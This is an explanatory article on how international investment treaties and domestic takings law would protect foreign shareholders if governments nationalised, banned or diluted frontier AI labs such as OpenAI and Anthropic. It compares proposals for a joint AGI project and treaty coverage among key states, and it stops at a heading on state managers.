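# Expropriation of foreign-owned AI companies under international investment law

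## Foreign investors in AI labs and the law that protects them

Expropriation is a state's taking of private property. International law allows a government to nationalise a company on its own territory, whoever owns the shares, but the owner's nationality affects what the government owes afterwards. Citizens can rely on the country's constitution and courts. Foreign owners usually can too, and they may also have rights under international law, which the government cannot cancel by passing a statute. A foreign shareholder may therefore recover the full value of their shares when a citizen with the same shares receives much less, or nothing.

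International investment law developed around mines, oil concessions and railways. It bears on artificial intelligence because several writers want governments to create a joint project, an AI development programme that they would found and oversee together. Such a project might absorb the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) or make their work illegal. Those companies have shareholders in many countries, some of whom could bring claims against the states responsible. No known arbitral award concerns the taking of an AI lab. The basic rules are well settled, but applying them to a lab depends on treaty wording and on analogy with older industries.

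### Who owns the labs

SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company, agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) says this would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its ownership to about 13%. It paid through its Vision Fund 2 in three instalments, the last on 1 October, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's November results. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, reports that SoftBank valued the holding at $99.6 billion. Compensation limited to the amount invested would be about $35 billion less than that valuation.

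Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a wider spread of foreign owners. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, co-led the round. Other investors included Temasek, also of Singapore, MGX of Abu Dhabi, and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. The announcement gave no percentages, but GIC's and MGX's holdings are evidently large. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) describes GIC as one of the largest shareholders, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, counts MGX among the main beneficiaries of the company's stock market listing in November.

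That flotation valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and raised a record $81 billion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). The shares then closed 17% higher, which took the valuation to just below $1.8 trillion, according to CNA. Ignoring dilution, a 1% stake would have been worth about $9.7 billion in May and nearly $18 billion in November. When prices move this much, the date on which a tribunal values a stake may affect compensation as much as the valuation method does.

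An investor can own a large part of a lab's value without having much control over it. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the majority of the board. The special shares that carry these powers give neither holder any economic rights. Ordinary shares have one vote each, and strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. If a government replaced Anthropic's board, a foreign fund would therefore lose very little power, and its complaint would have to be about financial loss.

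### Three designs for a joint project

Proposals for a joint project differ on what would remain of the existing companies, and this largely determines what kind of claim a shareholder would have.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the arrangement that would leave foreign investors in AI labs with the least. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be a single, highly secure facility, supported by its member states, and the only place in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. Members would require cloud providers to block larger training runs on their territory and would restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement. Narrow AI models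 would stay legal.

Under this plan, investors would keep their shares in a company whose main business had become illegal. The plan also raises a more direct property question, because MAGIC's researchers would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models. Most of those models belong to the labs, so the consortium would have to license, buy or take them. The paper expressly leaves aside the legislation that a ban would require.

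The philosopher William MacAskill prefers to copy Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave its member states votes in proportion to their investment and use. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty. Nine founding states would hold 67% of the equity, with 52% for the United States and 15% shared among the other eight. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale in stages. Companies could buy some of it and share the profits, but they would not get votes.

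This "Intelsat for AGI" would contract development to one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and would own the resulting models. Members would forbid training above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved and supervised it. That ceiling is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, though more than two years of growth in computing separate the two figures.

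For shareholders, much would depend on whether their lab won the contract. The winning lab would still have a business, possibly a very good one, but it would no longer own what it built. A losing lab would be in much the same position as under MAGIC. Which countries are members also matters. Japan and South Korea, home to SoftBank, Samsung and SK hynix, are among the proposed founders. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not, although they could join later.

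Governments could also compel the labs to merge. Bostrom (2025) mentions this less developed idea in an appendix to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, alongside a licensing law that would admit only one approved corporation. Shareholders in a merged lab would presumably receive shares in the combined company. Those shares might be valuable, and a foreign investor's dispute would then be over the exchange ratio and the rights attached to them.

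Bostrom mainly argues against government takeovers of any kind. Under "open global investment", AGI development would stay in one or more companies whose shares people and governments anywhere could buy, including rival powers, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. The host government would still regulate the companies, and could stop work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom wants these promises in treaties where possible, and suggests borrowing methods from oil and mining companies that work in unstable countries. For example, overseas holding companies could own some of the intellectual property, and data centres could be spread across several jurisdictions so that no single government could seize everything.

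One reason to protect foreign investors from expropriation is that governments may be tempted to seize a company with enormous profits, few employees and a central place in national security. Another is that protection may ease rivalry between states. Bostrom argues that a foreign power has somewhat less reason to race against the leading lab or sabotage it if it can buy shares in the lab and trust that it will keep them. On this view, governing AI well requires a low risk of expropriation, and investors' confidence matters as a means to good governance.

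MacAskill would reply that private competition makes it hard to slow down. Forethought tentatively proposes at least a short monopoly on AGI development, so that the developer can pause at dangerous moments. Bostrom says that a single licensed company could have the same room to pause. That seems right, but it creates a problem for his own argument, because licensing one company would ruin the shareholders of all the others, and the foreigners among them would have the kind of grievance that open investment is supposed to prevent.

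### The law in outline

Customary international law consists of rules that bind states, even without a treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Under these rules, a state may expropriate foreigners' property but must compensate them, and governments have long disagreed about how much it must pay.

The problems with customary international law for an investor are mostly procedural. A shareholder normally cannot take a foreign government to an international court. The investor usually starts in the courts of the host state, the state where the investment is located and whose measures are in dispute. If those courts give no remedy, the investor can ask its home state, the state whose nationality it holds, to take up the claim, which is called diplomatic protection. The home state can refuse, or give up the claim in exchange for something it wants more.

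Customary international law also limits shareholders' protection when a state harms their company. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. The court held that the injury was to the company, so in principle the claim belonged to Canada. It distinguished this from measures aimed at shareholders' own rights, such as the right to a dividend. Under customary law, shareholders therefore have a better case against a decree that transfers their shares than against a ban that ruins the company but leaves them holding the shares.

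States created bilateral investment treaties (BITs) largely to address these difficulties. In a BIT, each of two states promises to protect the other's investors. More than two thousand BITs are in force, and many trade agreements contain a similar chapter, but many pairs of states have neither. Most BITs count shares as a protected investment, including minority holdings, which avoids much of the *Barcelona Traction* problem.

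Bilateral investment treaties (BITs) usually cover two forms of expropriation. In direct expropriation, the state takes legal title to the investment or physically seizes it. In indirect expropriation, the owner keeps title but loses substantially all of the investment's value or control over it. A separate promise of fair and equitable treatment protects investors against arbitrary, unfair or unforeseeable state conduct, even if it does not amount to expropriation.

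States have defences against expropriation claims. Under the police powers doctrine, good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is normally not expropriation, even when it is expensive for the owner. Some treaties contain an essential security clause, which permits measures that a state needs to protect its vital security interests. A government can also withdraw from a treaty, but a sunset clause often protects existing investments for another 10 to 20 years.

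A BIT gets its force from investor-state arbitration, in which the investor sues the host state directly. Each state typically consents in the treaty to arbitrate with the other's investors, and an investor accepts that offer by filing a claim. The investor must usually wait first, often six months, to allow time for negotiation. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body in Washington. Others proceed under the rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law. Each side normally appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. The tribunal decides whether the treaty covers the investor, whether the state broke the treaty and what the state must pay. The investor's home state cannot veto a claim, even one it finds embarrassing.

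A typical treaty permits expropriation on four conditions, and the state has to meet all of them:

- **Public purpose.** Tribunals tend to defer to governments here, and reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe would very probably qualify.
- **Non-discrimination.** A law that removed foreign shareholders and left domestic ones in place would be in difficulty. So might one that paid only investors whose governments had joined the project.
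- **Due process.** Investors need reasonable notice and a real chance to challenge the taking and the valuation before an independent body. An overnight seizure of a lab's servers would put this under strain.
- **Compensation.** Many treaties ask for payment that is "prompt, adequate and effective", which usually means fair market value: the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is under compulsion.

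Compensation is one of the conditions for a lawful expropriation, so a government that takes a lab must pay for it even if it has excellent reasons for taking it. The distinction between expropriation and regulation is therefore important, because a state may owe a shareholder full market value if its action counts as expropriation but nothing if the same loss results from regulation.

### A worked example

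Suppose that a frontier lab in State A is worth $500 billion when State A and several other governments set up a joint project. The project will either absorb the lab or end its frontier work. Three foreign investors own shares in the lab.

| Investor | Stake | Value | BIT between home state and A? | Home state joins the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund B | 6% | $30 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Company C | 10% | $50 billion | No | Yes |
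| Fund D | 2% | $10 billion | Yes | No |

The values are simple proportions of $500 billion, and a tribunal might adjust them for the type of share. They are realistic by current standards. At the valuation Singh reports, SoftBank's holding in OpenAI is worth more than the $90 billion that B, C and D hold together.

Company C has the most to lose and the weakest legal position. Without a treaty, it must depend on A's courts or on diplomatic protection from its home state, which has joined the project and has little wish to quarrel with A. Fund D has a fifth as much at stake as Company C but the most straightforward claim, because it is covered by a treaty and its government took no part in the decision. Fund B can also take A to arbitration, but its own government helped create the project it is challenging.

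## Which foreign investors have a treaty to rely on

An investor can use a bilateral investment treaty (BIT) only if it has the nationality of one of the two states and has invested in the other. The *International Investment Agreements Navigator*, a database run by the UN trade and development body (UNCTAD), lists 2,235 BITs in force and 421 other treaties with investment provisions. The 193 UN members form 18,528 pairs, so BITs cover roughly one pair in eight. Trade agreements cover some of the remaining pairs.

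### Coverage among the states that matter for AI

The table compares twelve home states with four possible host states. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have major AI developers, and the United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres. The entries come from the database's country lists, UNCTAD's *United States of America*, *United Kingdom* and *United Arab Emirates*, and from UNCTAD's list for China. The years show when each treaty was signed.

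| Investor's home state | US as host | UK as host | China as host | UAE as host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | None | None | None |
| United Kingdom | None | – | BIT, 1986 | BIT, 1992 |
| France | None | None | BIT, 2007 | BIT, 1991 |
| Netherlands | None | None | BIT, 2001 | BIT signed 2013, not in force |
| China | None | BIT, 1986 | – | BIT, 1993 |
| Japan | None | Trade agreement (CPTPP) | BIT, 1988 | BIT, 2018 |
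| South Korea | Trade agreement, 2007 | BIT, 1976 | BIT, 2007 | BIT, 2002 |
| Singapore | Trade agreement, 2003 | BIT, 1975 | Trade agreement, 2008 | BIT, 2011 |
| UAE | None | BIT, 1992 | BIT, 1993 | – |
| Saudi Arabia | None | None | BIT, 1996 | Regional agreements only |
| Qatar | None | BIT signed 2009, not in force | BIT, 1999 | Regional agreements only |
| Canada | Trade agreement, no arbitration | CPTPP, if ratified between the two | BIT, 2012 | BIT signed 2025, not in force |

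The United States has the most valuable labs but the least treaty coverage for foreign investors. Of the eleven other states, only South Korea and Singapore have agreements that let their investors take the United States to arbitration. No such agreement covers SoftBank's holding in OpenAI or MGX's stake in Anthropic. Singapore's GIC and Temasek and South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix do have an agreement to rely on.

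The United States does sign investment treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)* (2021) counts binding agreements with more than 50 countries, and UNCTAD lists 39 American BITs in force. But the partners are countries such as Rwanda, Mongolia, Jamaica and Senegal, where the United States mostly wanted to protect its own investors. It has no BIT with any of the other states in the table.

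Several agreements on the American list are less useful to investors than they look. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, has an investment chapter, but the United States and Canada no longer accept arbitration with each other's investors. A temporary exception for older investments ended in 2023. The "trade and investment framework" agreements with the Gulf states set up talks between officials and give investors no protection. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with Japan and Canada in 2016 but withdrew before it took effect. The remaining members revived most of the text as the CPTPP. Britain joined in December 2024, which gave Japanese investors treaty rights there. Canada had not ratified Britain's membership at that point, so a Canadian investor would need to check that it has since done so.

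Japan, South Korea, France and the Netherlands also have older commercial treaties with the United States, usually called treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation. The Japanese treaty, from 1953, forbids either state to take the property of the other's companies without prompt payment of just compensation. SoftBank could not sue under it; only Japan could, at the International Court of Justice. The United States used a treaty of this kind in *ELSI* (1989) to sue Italy on behalf of Raytheon, the American owner of an Italian electronics company. The court heard the claim but rejected it on the merits. Japan could bring a similar claim for SoftBank if it were willing to sue its main ally.

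China, by contrast, has a treaty with every other state in the table except the United States. Its treaty with the Netherlands also protects Chinese investors there and is the basis of the claim over the chipmaker Nexperia. UNCTAD's *Singapore* shows that Singapore has agreements in force with all eleven other states, which makes it an attractive place to put a holding company.

### Covered investors

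A covered investor is a person or company that the treaty treats as a national of the other state. For companies, the usual test is the place of incorporation, though some treaties also require a head office or real business there. The test applies to the company that holds the shares. If a venture fund has its managers in Tokyo, its partnership in an offshore jurisdiction and its money from five countries, the managers' nationality may not matter. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a client alert from a law firm that acts in investment disputes, advises checking the nationality and ownership of each entity in the chain, since an economic interest in a fund does not by itself give treaty protection.

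Sovereign wealth funds face a further problem because the convention behind ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, allows claims by "nationals" of another state but not by the state itself. Tribunals have decided whether state-owned claimants qualify by looking at what they were doing. In *CSOB v. Slovakia* (1999), the tribunal accepted a claim by a Czech bank under state control because the bank's activities were commercial, even when they served government policy. A fund that buys a small stake in an AI lab for the return should therefore qualify, but one that invests to secure its government's access to advanced AI could have more trouble.

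GIC manages the Singapore government's money. If the government legally owns the shares, the government may be the proper claimant, and it could not use ICSID, which requires an investor to be a national of a state rather than a state itself. Arbitration under the UNCITRAL rules has no such requirement, and American agreements usually define investors broadly enough to include the treaty partner's government and the companies it owns. GIC's lawyers could probably find a way to bring a claim, but they would have to choose the forum carefully.

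### Covered investments

Many treaties protect "every kind of asset", including the 1993 treaty between China and the UAE (text published by the World Trade Institute). American agreements are somewhat narrower because they require the asset to have the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit and some risk. ICSID tribunals often require similar characteristics, even where the treaty does not.

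Non-voting shares should qualify as ordinary minority holdings do, because the investor has put capital at risk in return for part of the profits. Voting power matters when an investor wants to claim on behalf of the company, because American agreements allow such claims only if the investor owns or controls it.

Startups often raise money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a later funding round. Many treaties list loans and bonds as investments, but Quinn Emanuel warns that some exclude short-term commercial claims or debt that doesn't meet a minimum maturity. A three-year note that converts into equity is fairly likely to qualify as an investment, but an unpaid invoice may not.

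Whether a contract for computing power counts as an investment may depend on its terms. A lab that rents a foreign company's chips by the month is buying a service, and tribunals tend to treat ordinary sales contracts as trade. If the same lab commits billions of dollars to a data centre for fifteen years, with rights over the site and its power supply, the arrangement is much closer to the concessions around which investment law developed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists grid-connection rights, land leases, permits and intellectual property among the assets that may qualify. It puts Microsoft's investment in AI infrastructure in the UAE at $15.2 billion, but the table lists no treaty that an American investor there could rely on.

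Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are harder to classify. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (McLaughlin, 2023) argues that algorithms and source code are protected investments if the relevant domestic law recognises them as intellectual property, whether as copyright, patents or trade secrets. The paper does not discuss weights specifically, but its argument extends to them with some changes. Copyright generally requires a human author, and no human writes weights. Patent offices are wary of mathematical models with no specific technical use. Trade secrecy fits better. The European Union's directive protects information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This covers closely guarded weights but not weights that anyone can download.

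Training data is less clearly an investment. McLaughlin found no arbitral decision on the question, and the two earlier analyses that the article discusses disagree. A tribunal may never need to decide whether each asset is an investment, because tribunals usually look at an investment as a whole. A shareholder can also present the loss of weights and data as a loss in the value of its shares.

Treaty claims are also harder for foreign investors in many Chinese technology companies, who buy shares in a Cayman Islands company. Because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, the Cayman company often controls the operating business through contracts instead of owning it. An American shareholder has no investment treaty with China to rely on. A French shareholder does, but would have to show that the treaty covers indirect investments and that the contracts did not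 unlawfully evade the ownership rules.

The Cayman company could try to bring a claim as a British company under the 1986 treaty between Britain and China. In the World Trade Institute's text, the treaty covers people from British overseas territories only if the two governments have extended it to that territory. A Cayman company would probably need such an extension too.

### Shareholders and *Barcelona Traction*

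In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of shareholders, even though Belgium said its nationals owned about 88% of the company and even though Canada had stopped pursuing the company's case with Spain. The judges reasoned that if every shareholder's government could sue, competing claims would make international business insecure. They added that shareholders who wanted more protection should look to treaties.

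The rule is harsher for foreign shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic than it was for the Belgian shareholders in *Barcelona Traction*. Both labs are American companies, so if the United States ruined one of them, only the United States itself would have a claim for the harm to the company. The court in *Barcelona Traction* left open whether the shareholders' state could act in that situation. In *Diallo* (2007) it largely ruled this out, refusing to let Guinea claim for harm it said Congo had done to two Congolese companies owned by a Guinean businessman.

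Under a BIT, the shareholder claims for a loss to its own property, relying on a promise the host state made to investors of the shareholder's nationality. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2003), an American company with 29% of an Argentine gas transporter brought a claim over measures aimed at the transporter, and the tribunal found no bar to the claim in international law. The court's worry about competing claims was still reasonable. An American businessman and his Dutch company brought separate treaty cases over the same Czech television station, and in 2001 he lost and the company won.

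The law is unsettled on whether Anthropic's foreign shareholders could recover for a fall in the value of their shares caused by harm to the company. The United States has long argued that, under its agreements, a shareholder claiming on its own behalf can recover only for harm to its own rights, which excludes this kind of loss. In *Kappes v. Guatemala* (2020), most of the tribunal rejected that reading of a very similar agreement, and one arbitrator dissented. The Korean and Singaporean investors could not claim on Anthropic's behalf instead, because none of them controls it. If a tribunal accepted the American argument, they could still challenge a decree that transferred their shares, but they might not be able to challenge a ban that made those shares worthless.

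### Routing an investment through another country

An investor whose home country has no treaty with the host state can sometimes gain treaty protection by holding its shares through a company in a country that does. For example, a Japanese fund might buy into an American lab through a Singaporean subsidiary and rely on the agreement between Singapore and the United States. Critics call this treaty shopping, but tribunals generally permit it within limits.

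A denial-of-benefits clause lets the host state refuse treaty protection to a company that is owned or controlled by investors from a country outside the treaty and has no substantial business where it is registered. In *Pac Rim v. El Salvador*, a Canadian mining group moved a subsidiary from the Cayman Islands to Nevada and then claimed under the Central American trade agreement with the United States. The tribunal decided that El Salvador could deny the agreement's benefits because the subsidiary had no substantial business in Nevada.

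American agreements normally contain a denial-of-benefits clause, so the Japanese fund's Singaporean subsidiary would need to have staff and premises and make real decisions. British treaties in force typically have no such clause, according to the legal publisher Legal 500, so a holding company with little more than an address might be able to bring a claim against Britain.

Timing also limits which investors can rely on a treaty. The Australian government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in February 2011, and that company sued under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia. In *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015), the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights because the dispute was already foreseeable when the group restructured, and the group had restructured mainly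 to gain access to the treaty.

Changing domicile earlier is much safer. Mealey's *Malaysian Entity’s Banking Claims Against Bahrain Survive Preliminary Objections* (2026) reports that, in a case over a €248 million investment in Bahraini banks, a tribunal found that the Malaysian claimant, NICO, had not abused the process by changing its domicile in the decade before the dispute.

It is hard for AI investors to know when a dispute becomes foreseeable. Academic proposals for a joint project date from at least 2023, but it would be odd if a think-tank paper were enough to stop every investor from restructuring to gain treaty protection. A bill in the legislature probably would be enough. A government announcement naming the labs it intended to absorb probably would be too, judging by the Australian case, where Philip Morris restructured before there was any statute. Formal talks between governments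 are a harder case, particularly if they are secret. An investor that wants treaty protection has good reason to arrange it while a takeover is still only an idea.

### What the early Chinese treaties allow

China has many investment treaties, but its early BITs typically let investors arbitrate only disputes over the amount of compensation for expropriation. All other complaints, including unfair treatment, go to the host state's courts or to talks between the governments. Legal 500 dates a newer generation of Chinese treaties, with much broader protection, from 1998. The treaties with France, the Netherlands, South Korea and Canada are from this newer generation, while those with Britain, Japan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are older.

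The early wording causes trouble when a government denies that it expropriated anything, because there is then no amount to discuss. This came up in *Sanum v. Laos*. Sanum, a Macau company, had invested in casinos and hotels in Laos and complained that unfair taxes had deprived it of the benefits. It claimed under China's 1993 treaty with Laos, which allowed arbitration of a dispute "involving the amount of compensation for expropriation", but not if the investor had already gone to the local courts.

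The tribunal decided that it could also rule on whether an expropriation had happened, because an investor who had to ask a Lao court first would lose its right to arbitrate. Singapore's Court of Appeal agreed in 2016 (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2017). It also held that the treaty covered Macau, although Macau was under Portuguese administration when China signed it. China objected that its investment treaties do not extend to Macau or Hong Kong. A Hong Kong holding company that relies on one is therefore likely to face a challenge over whether the treaty covers it.

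Other tribunals have read such clauses narrowly. In *China Heilongjiang v. Mongolia* (2017) the arbitrators refused to decide whether Mongolia had expropriated a Chinese mining investment, and in 2023 Singaporean investors lost a phosphate-mining case against China for a similar reason. On the narrow reading, investors can still take a state to arbitration if it openly nationalises a lab by statute, because only the amount of compensation is in dispute, but not if it bans the lab's work and denies having taken anything. The design of a joint project could therefore determine whether investors relying on an early Chinese treaty can go to arbitration.

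An investor whose treaty has a weak arbitration clause may be able to use its most-favoured-nation clause, a promise to treat investors from the treaty partner at least as well as those from any third country. The investor can argue that this promise entitles it to the better arbitration clause in the host state's treaty with another country. Sweden's Supreme Court accepted this argument in principle in June 2026, in a case between a British-Georgian investor and Georgia. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different?* notes that the clause in that case was unusual because it expressly covered the article on dispute settlement. Tribunals are divided on vaguer clauses, and an investor with an early Chinese treaty cannot safely rely on one.

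### Remedies without a treaty

An investor without a treaty can still ask its government for diplomatic protection, with the drawbacks already described.

Some countries offer arbitration in their own investment laws. UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025) counts 132 such laws, of which about 17% give advance consent to arbitration. Most are in developing countries, and nine out of ten of the 99 known cases have been against developing economies. El Salvador had such a law, so the *Pac Rim* tribunal could still hear the mining claim after rejecting it under the trade agreement, though the company lost on the merits. The United States and Britain have no comparable statute. The largest award in these cases, according to UNCTAD's data, is $905 million, less than 1% of the value of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI.

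For most foreign shareholders in an American lab, the best remedy outside a treaty is a claim in an American court. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that this protects foreigners. In 1917 the government had requisitioned two ships that a New York yard was building for a Russian company. It argued that the company could not sue, because a statute limited such claims to foreigners whose governments gave Americans the same right, and the United States did not recognise the Soviet government. The court held that the company was an "alien friend" with a constitutional right to compensation, and declined to read the statute as taking that right away.

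The decision helps SoftBank and MGX, but it does not protect investors from a country at war with the United States. Shareholders also face an American rule similar to the one in *Barcelona Traction*. After the government acquired about 80% of the insurer AIG in the 2008 financial crisis, a major shareholder, Starr International, sued over the dilution of its stake. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the claim belonged to AIG. A government would be in a weaker position if it took the shares themselves, because the shareholder would have lost its own property.

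Foreign investors have different domestic rights in other host states. In Britain, they can rely on the property guarantee in the European Convention on Human Rights. China's foreign investment law requires fair and reasonable compensation for expropriation, but an investor would have to enforce that requirement against the state in Chinese courts.

### Fund B, Company C and Fund D

The three investors in the worked example have close real-life counterparts if State A is the United States and the project follows MacAskill's plan. Samsung and SK hynix resemble Fund B because a treaty covers them and their home state would be a founder. SoftBank resembles Company C because Japan would be a founder but has no modern investment treaty with the United States. GIC and Temasek resemble Fund D. MGX has no counterpart in the example because it would have neither a treaty nor a home government in the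 project.

Fund B and Fund D should confirm that the company registered as the shareholder has the nationality its treaty requires and, if A's treaties contain a denial-of-benefits clause, that it does real business in its home state. Fund B keeps its right to arbitrate even though its home state helped found the project, at least while the treaty remains in force between the two governments.

If Fund D is a sovereign wealth fund, it also has to show that it invested commercially, or use a forum that does not require this. If A bans the lab's work but does not take the shares, both funds may have to defeat the United States' argument about shareholders' losses.

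Company C has no treaty to rely on, but it could have moved its shares in the lab to a subsidiary with real operations in a country that has a BIT with A, as a Japanese investor might do through Singapore. C would have needed to do this before A announced anything, because a tribunal would probably treat the move as an abuse once A had named the lab as a target. After that, C would have to rely mainly on A's courts. It would do best there if A took the shares outright, because C could then claim for its own property rather than the lab's.

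## Taking ownership or control of a lab

A foreign shareholder protected by a treaty still has to show that the government expropriated something. A joint project could absorb a lab through a statute that transfers all its shares. It could also make the lab issue new shares to the state, put state managers in charge, order the lab to hand over its weights and code, or hire away its staff. The project might gain much the same capabilities in each case, but the shareholders' claims would range from very strong to nearly hopeless.

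### Title and control

Dolzer (2022) notes in *Expropriation* that states now rarely expropriate directly, by openly taking title or physically seizing property, because doing so damages their reputation with other investors. In an indirect expropriation, the owner keeps title, and the government usually denies having taken anything and so offers no compensation.

Tribunals normally require a "substantial deprivation" before they call a measure an indirect expropriation. In *Sempra v. Argentina* (2007), a case about an American energy company's shares in Argentine gas distributors, the tribunal listed conduct that would meet the test:

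- taking control of the investment away from the investor, or running the company day to day
- detaining the company's officials or employees, or supervising their work
- interfering in its administration or in the appointment of its managers
- obstructing the payment of dividends
- depriving the company of its property or control, in whole or in part

Argentina's freeze on gas tariffs cost Sempra a great deal of money, but Argentina had done none of these things, so the expropriation claim failed. Sempra won on fair and equitable treatment instead. A committee later annulled the award because of how the tribunal handled Argentina's emergency defence, an issue unrelated to this list.

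To decide whether a measure is an indirect expropriation, the American model treaty directs tribunals to weigh its economic impact, its interference with the investor's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. A fall in value alone does not prove indirect expropriation. The US agreement with South Korea has an annex with a similar test, so Samsung and SK hynix would have to argue any such claim under it.

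The *Sempra* list best suits an investor who ran a company and then lost it. If State A replaced the lab's managers, Fund D, which owns 2% of the lab, would probably have to show that its shares had lost nearly all their value, or that it could no longer sell them or collect dividends.

### Taking shares and diluting them

A statute that transferred every share to the project would be direct expropriation. Fund B would lose shares worth $30 billion and Fund D shares worth $10 billion. Neither would need to prove that it had controlled the lab, and *Barcelona Traction* would not bar their claims, because the shares were their own property. Even if the statute gave them shares in a merged company in exchange, A would still have taken the old ones.

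Compulsory dilution is harder to classify. Suppose A makes the lab issue as many new shares as already exist and takes them all without paying. A now owns half the lab. Fund D still has every share it bought, but its stake has fallen from 2% to 1% of the lab, and from $10 billion to $5 billion in value. In general, if the state receives a fraction *s* of the enlarged company for free, every other shareholder's stake loses that fraction of its value. If A paid $500 billion for the new shares, the lab would be worth $1 trillion and Fund D's 1% would still be worth $10 billion.

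Losing half the value would usually fall short of substantial deprivation, because tribunals look for a total or near-total loss. A free issue of shares that gave A 90% would be much more likely to qualify. A could also reach 50% by confiscating half of each shareholder's shares. The financial loss would be the same, but a well-advised government would issue new shares instead, because confiscation would give A legal title to half of Fund D's shares, which looks like direct expropriation.

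The shareholders could answer that the state has taken part of their investment. Tribunals disagree about partial expropriation, as Dolzer shows. In *Electrabel v. Hungary*, the tribunal rejected it because an investor could always win by dividing its investment into small enough parts. Other tribunals have accepted it where the lost right could have been an investment by itself. In *Ampal-American v. Egypt*, for example, the tribunal treated the withdrawal of a tax-free-zone licence as a direct taking, although the rest of the project survived.

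*Eureko v. Poland* would help some early investors in a lab. Eureko bought a minority stake in a Polish insurer, with a right to buy enough further shares to gain control. Poland withdrew that right but left Eureko's existing shares alone, and the tribunal found that the right could be expropriated separately from the shares. Venture investors often negotiate a right to buy newly issued shares so that they can keep their percentage, and a compulsory share issue to the state would override that right. These rights usually end when a company lists on a stock market, so Anthropic's investors may no longer have them.

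The company's financial condition also matters. In *Marfin v. Cyprus* (2018), a Greek investor lost its claim over the government's rescue of a Cypriot bank with new capital, which heavily diluted the other shareholders. The bank was failing and needed the money, whereas a lab worth $500 billion would not need rescuing.

American politicians proposed both compelled and negotiated stakes in AI companies in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the federal government to take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers, arguing that they had built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, Somin (2026) replies that this would violate the Fifth Amendment and that taking half of a business is still a taking.

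Under an investment treaty, Somin's argument would be very strong if the government took existing shares and less certain if it made the companies issue new ones. Sanders's argument about collective knowledge would not help the United States much in denying that it had expropriated anything. It might justify a tax, or payments to writers and artists, but the foreign shareholders would still have lost property they had paid for.

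Congress could try to call the transfer a tax. Under the agreement with South Korea, an investor challenging a tax as expropriation must first ask the two countries' tax authorities whether it is one. If both agree within six months that it is not, the investor cannot pursue that claim. This is an exception to the general rule that a home state cannot veto its investors' claims, and it could hurt Samsung and SK hynix if South Korea had joined the project.

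A negotiated stake requires the company's consent. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes CNBC's estimate that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. President Trump had already said he wanted to discuss government stakes with the heads of AI companies.

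If OpenAI gave the shares away, SoftBank would lose about a twentieth of the value of its holding, roughly $5 billion at the most recent valuation. But OpenAI's own board would have issued the shares, so SoftBank's complaint would normally be against the directors under company law.

A company's gift of shares to the government could still be expropriation if the company did not freely consent. Techdirt portrays the stake as something Trump was demanding in return for leaving AI companies alone. In *Desert Line v. Yemen* (2008), the tribunal refused to hold a construction company to a settlement it had signed under pressure that included threats and arrests. An AI company that gave up shares because it feared losing government contracts would have a much weaker argument, since hard bargaining is common in business. But if officials had threatened to shut it down without legal basis, a tribunal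 might well treat the gift as compelled.

### State managers

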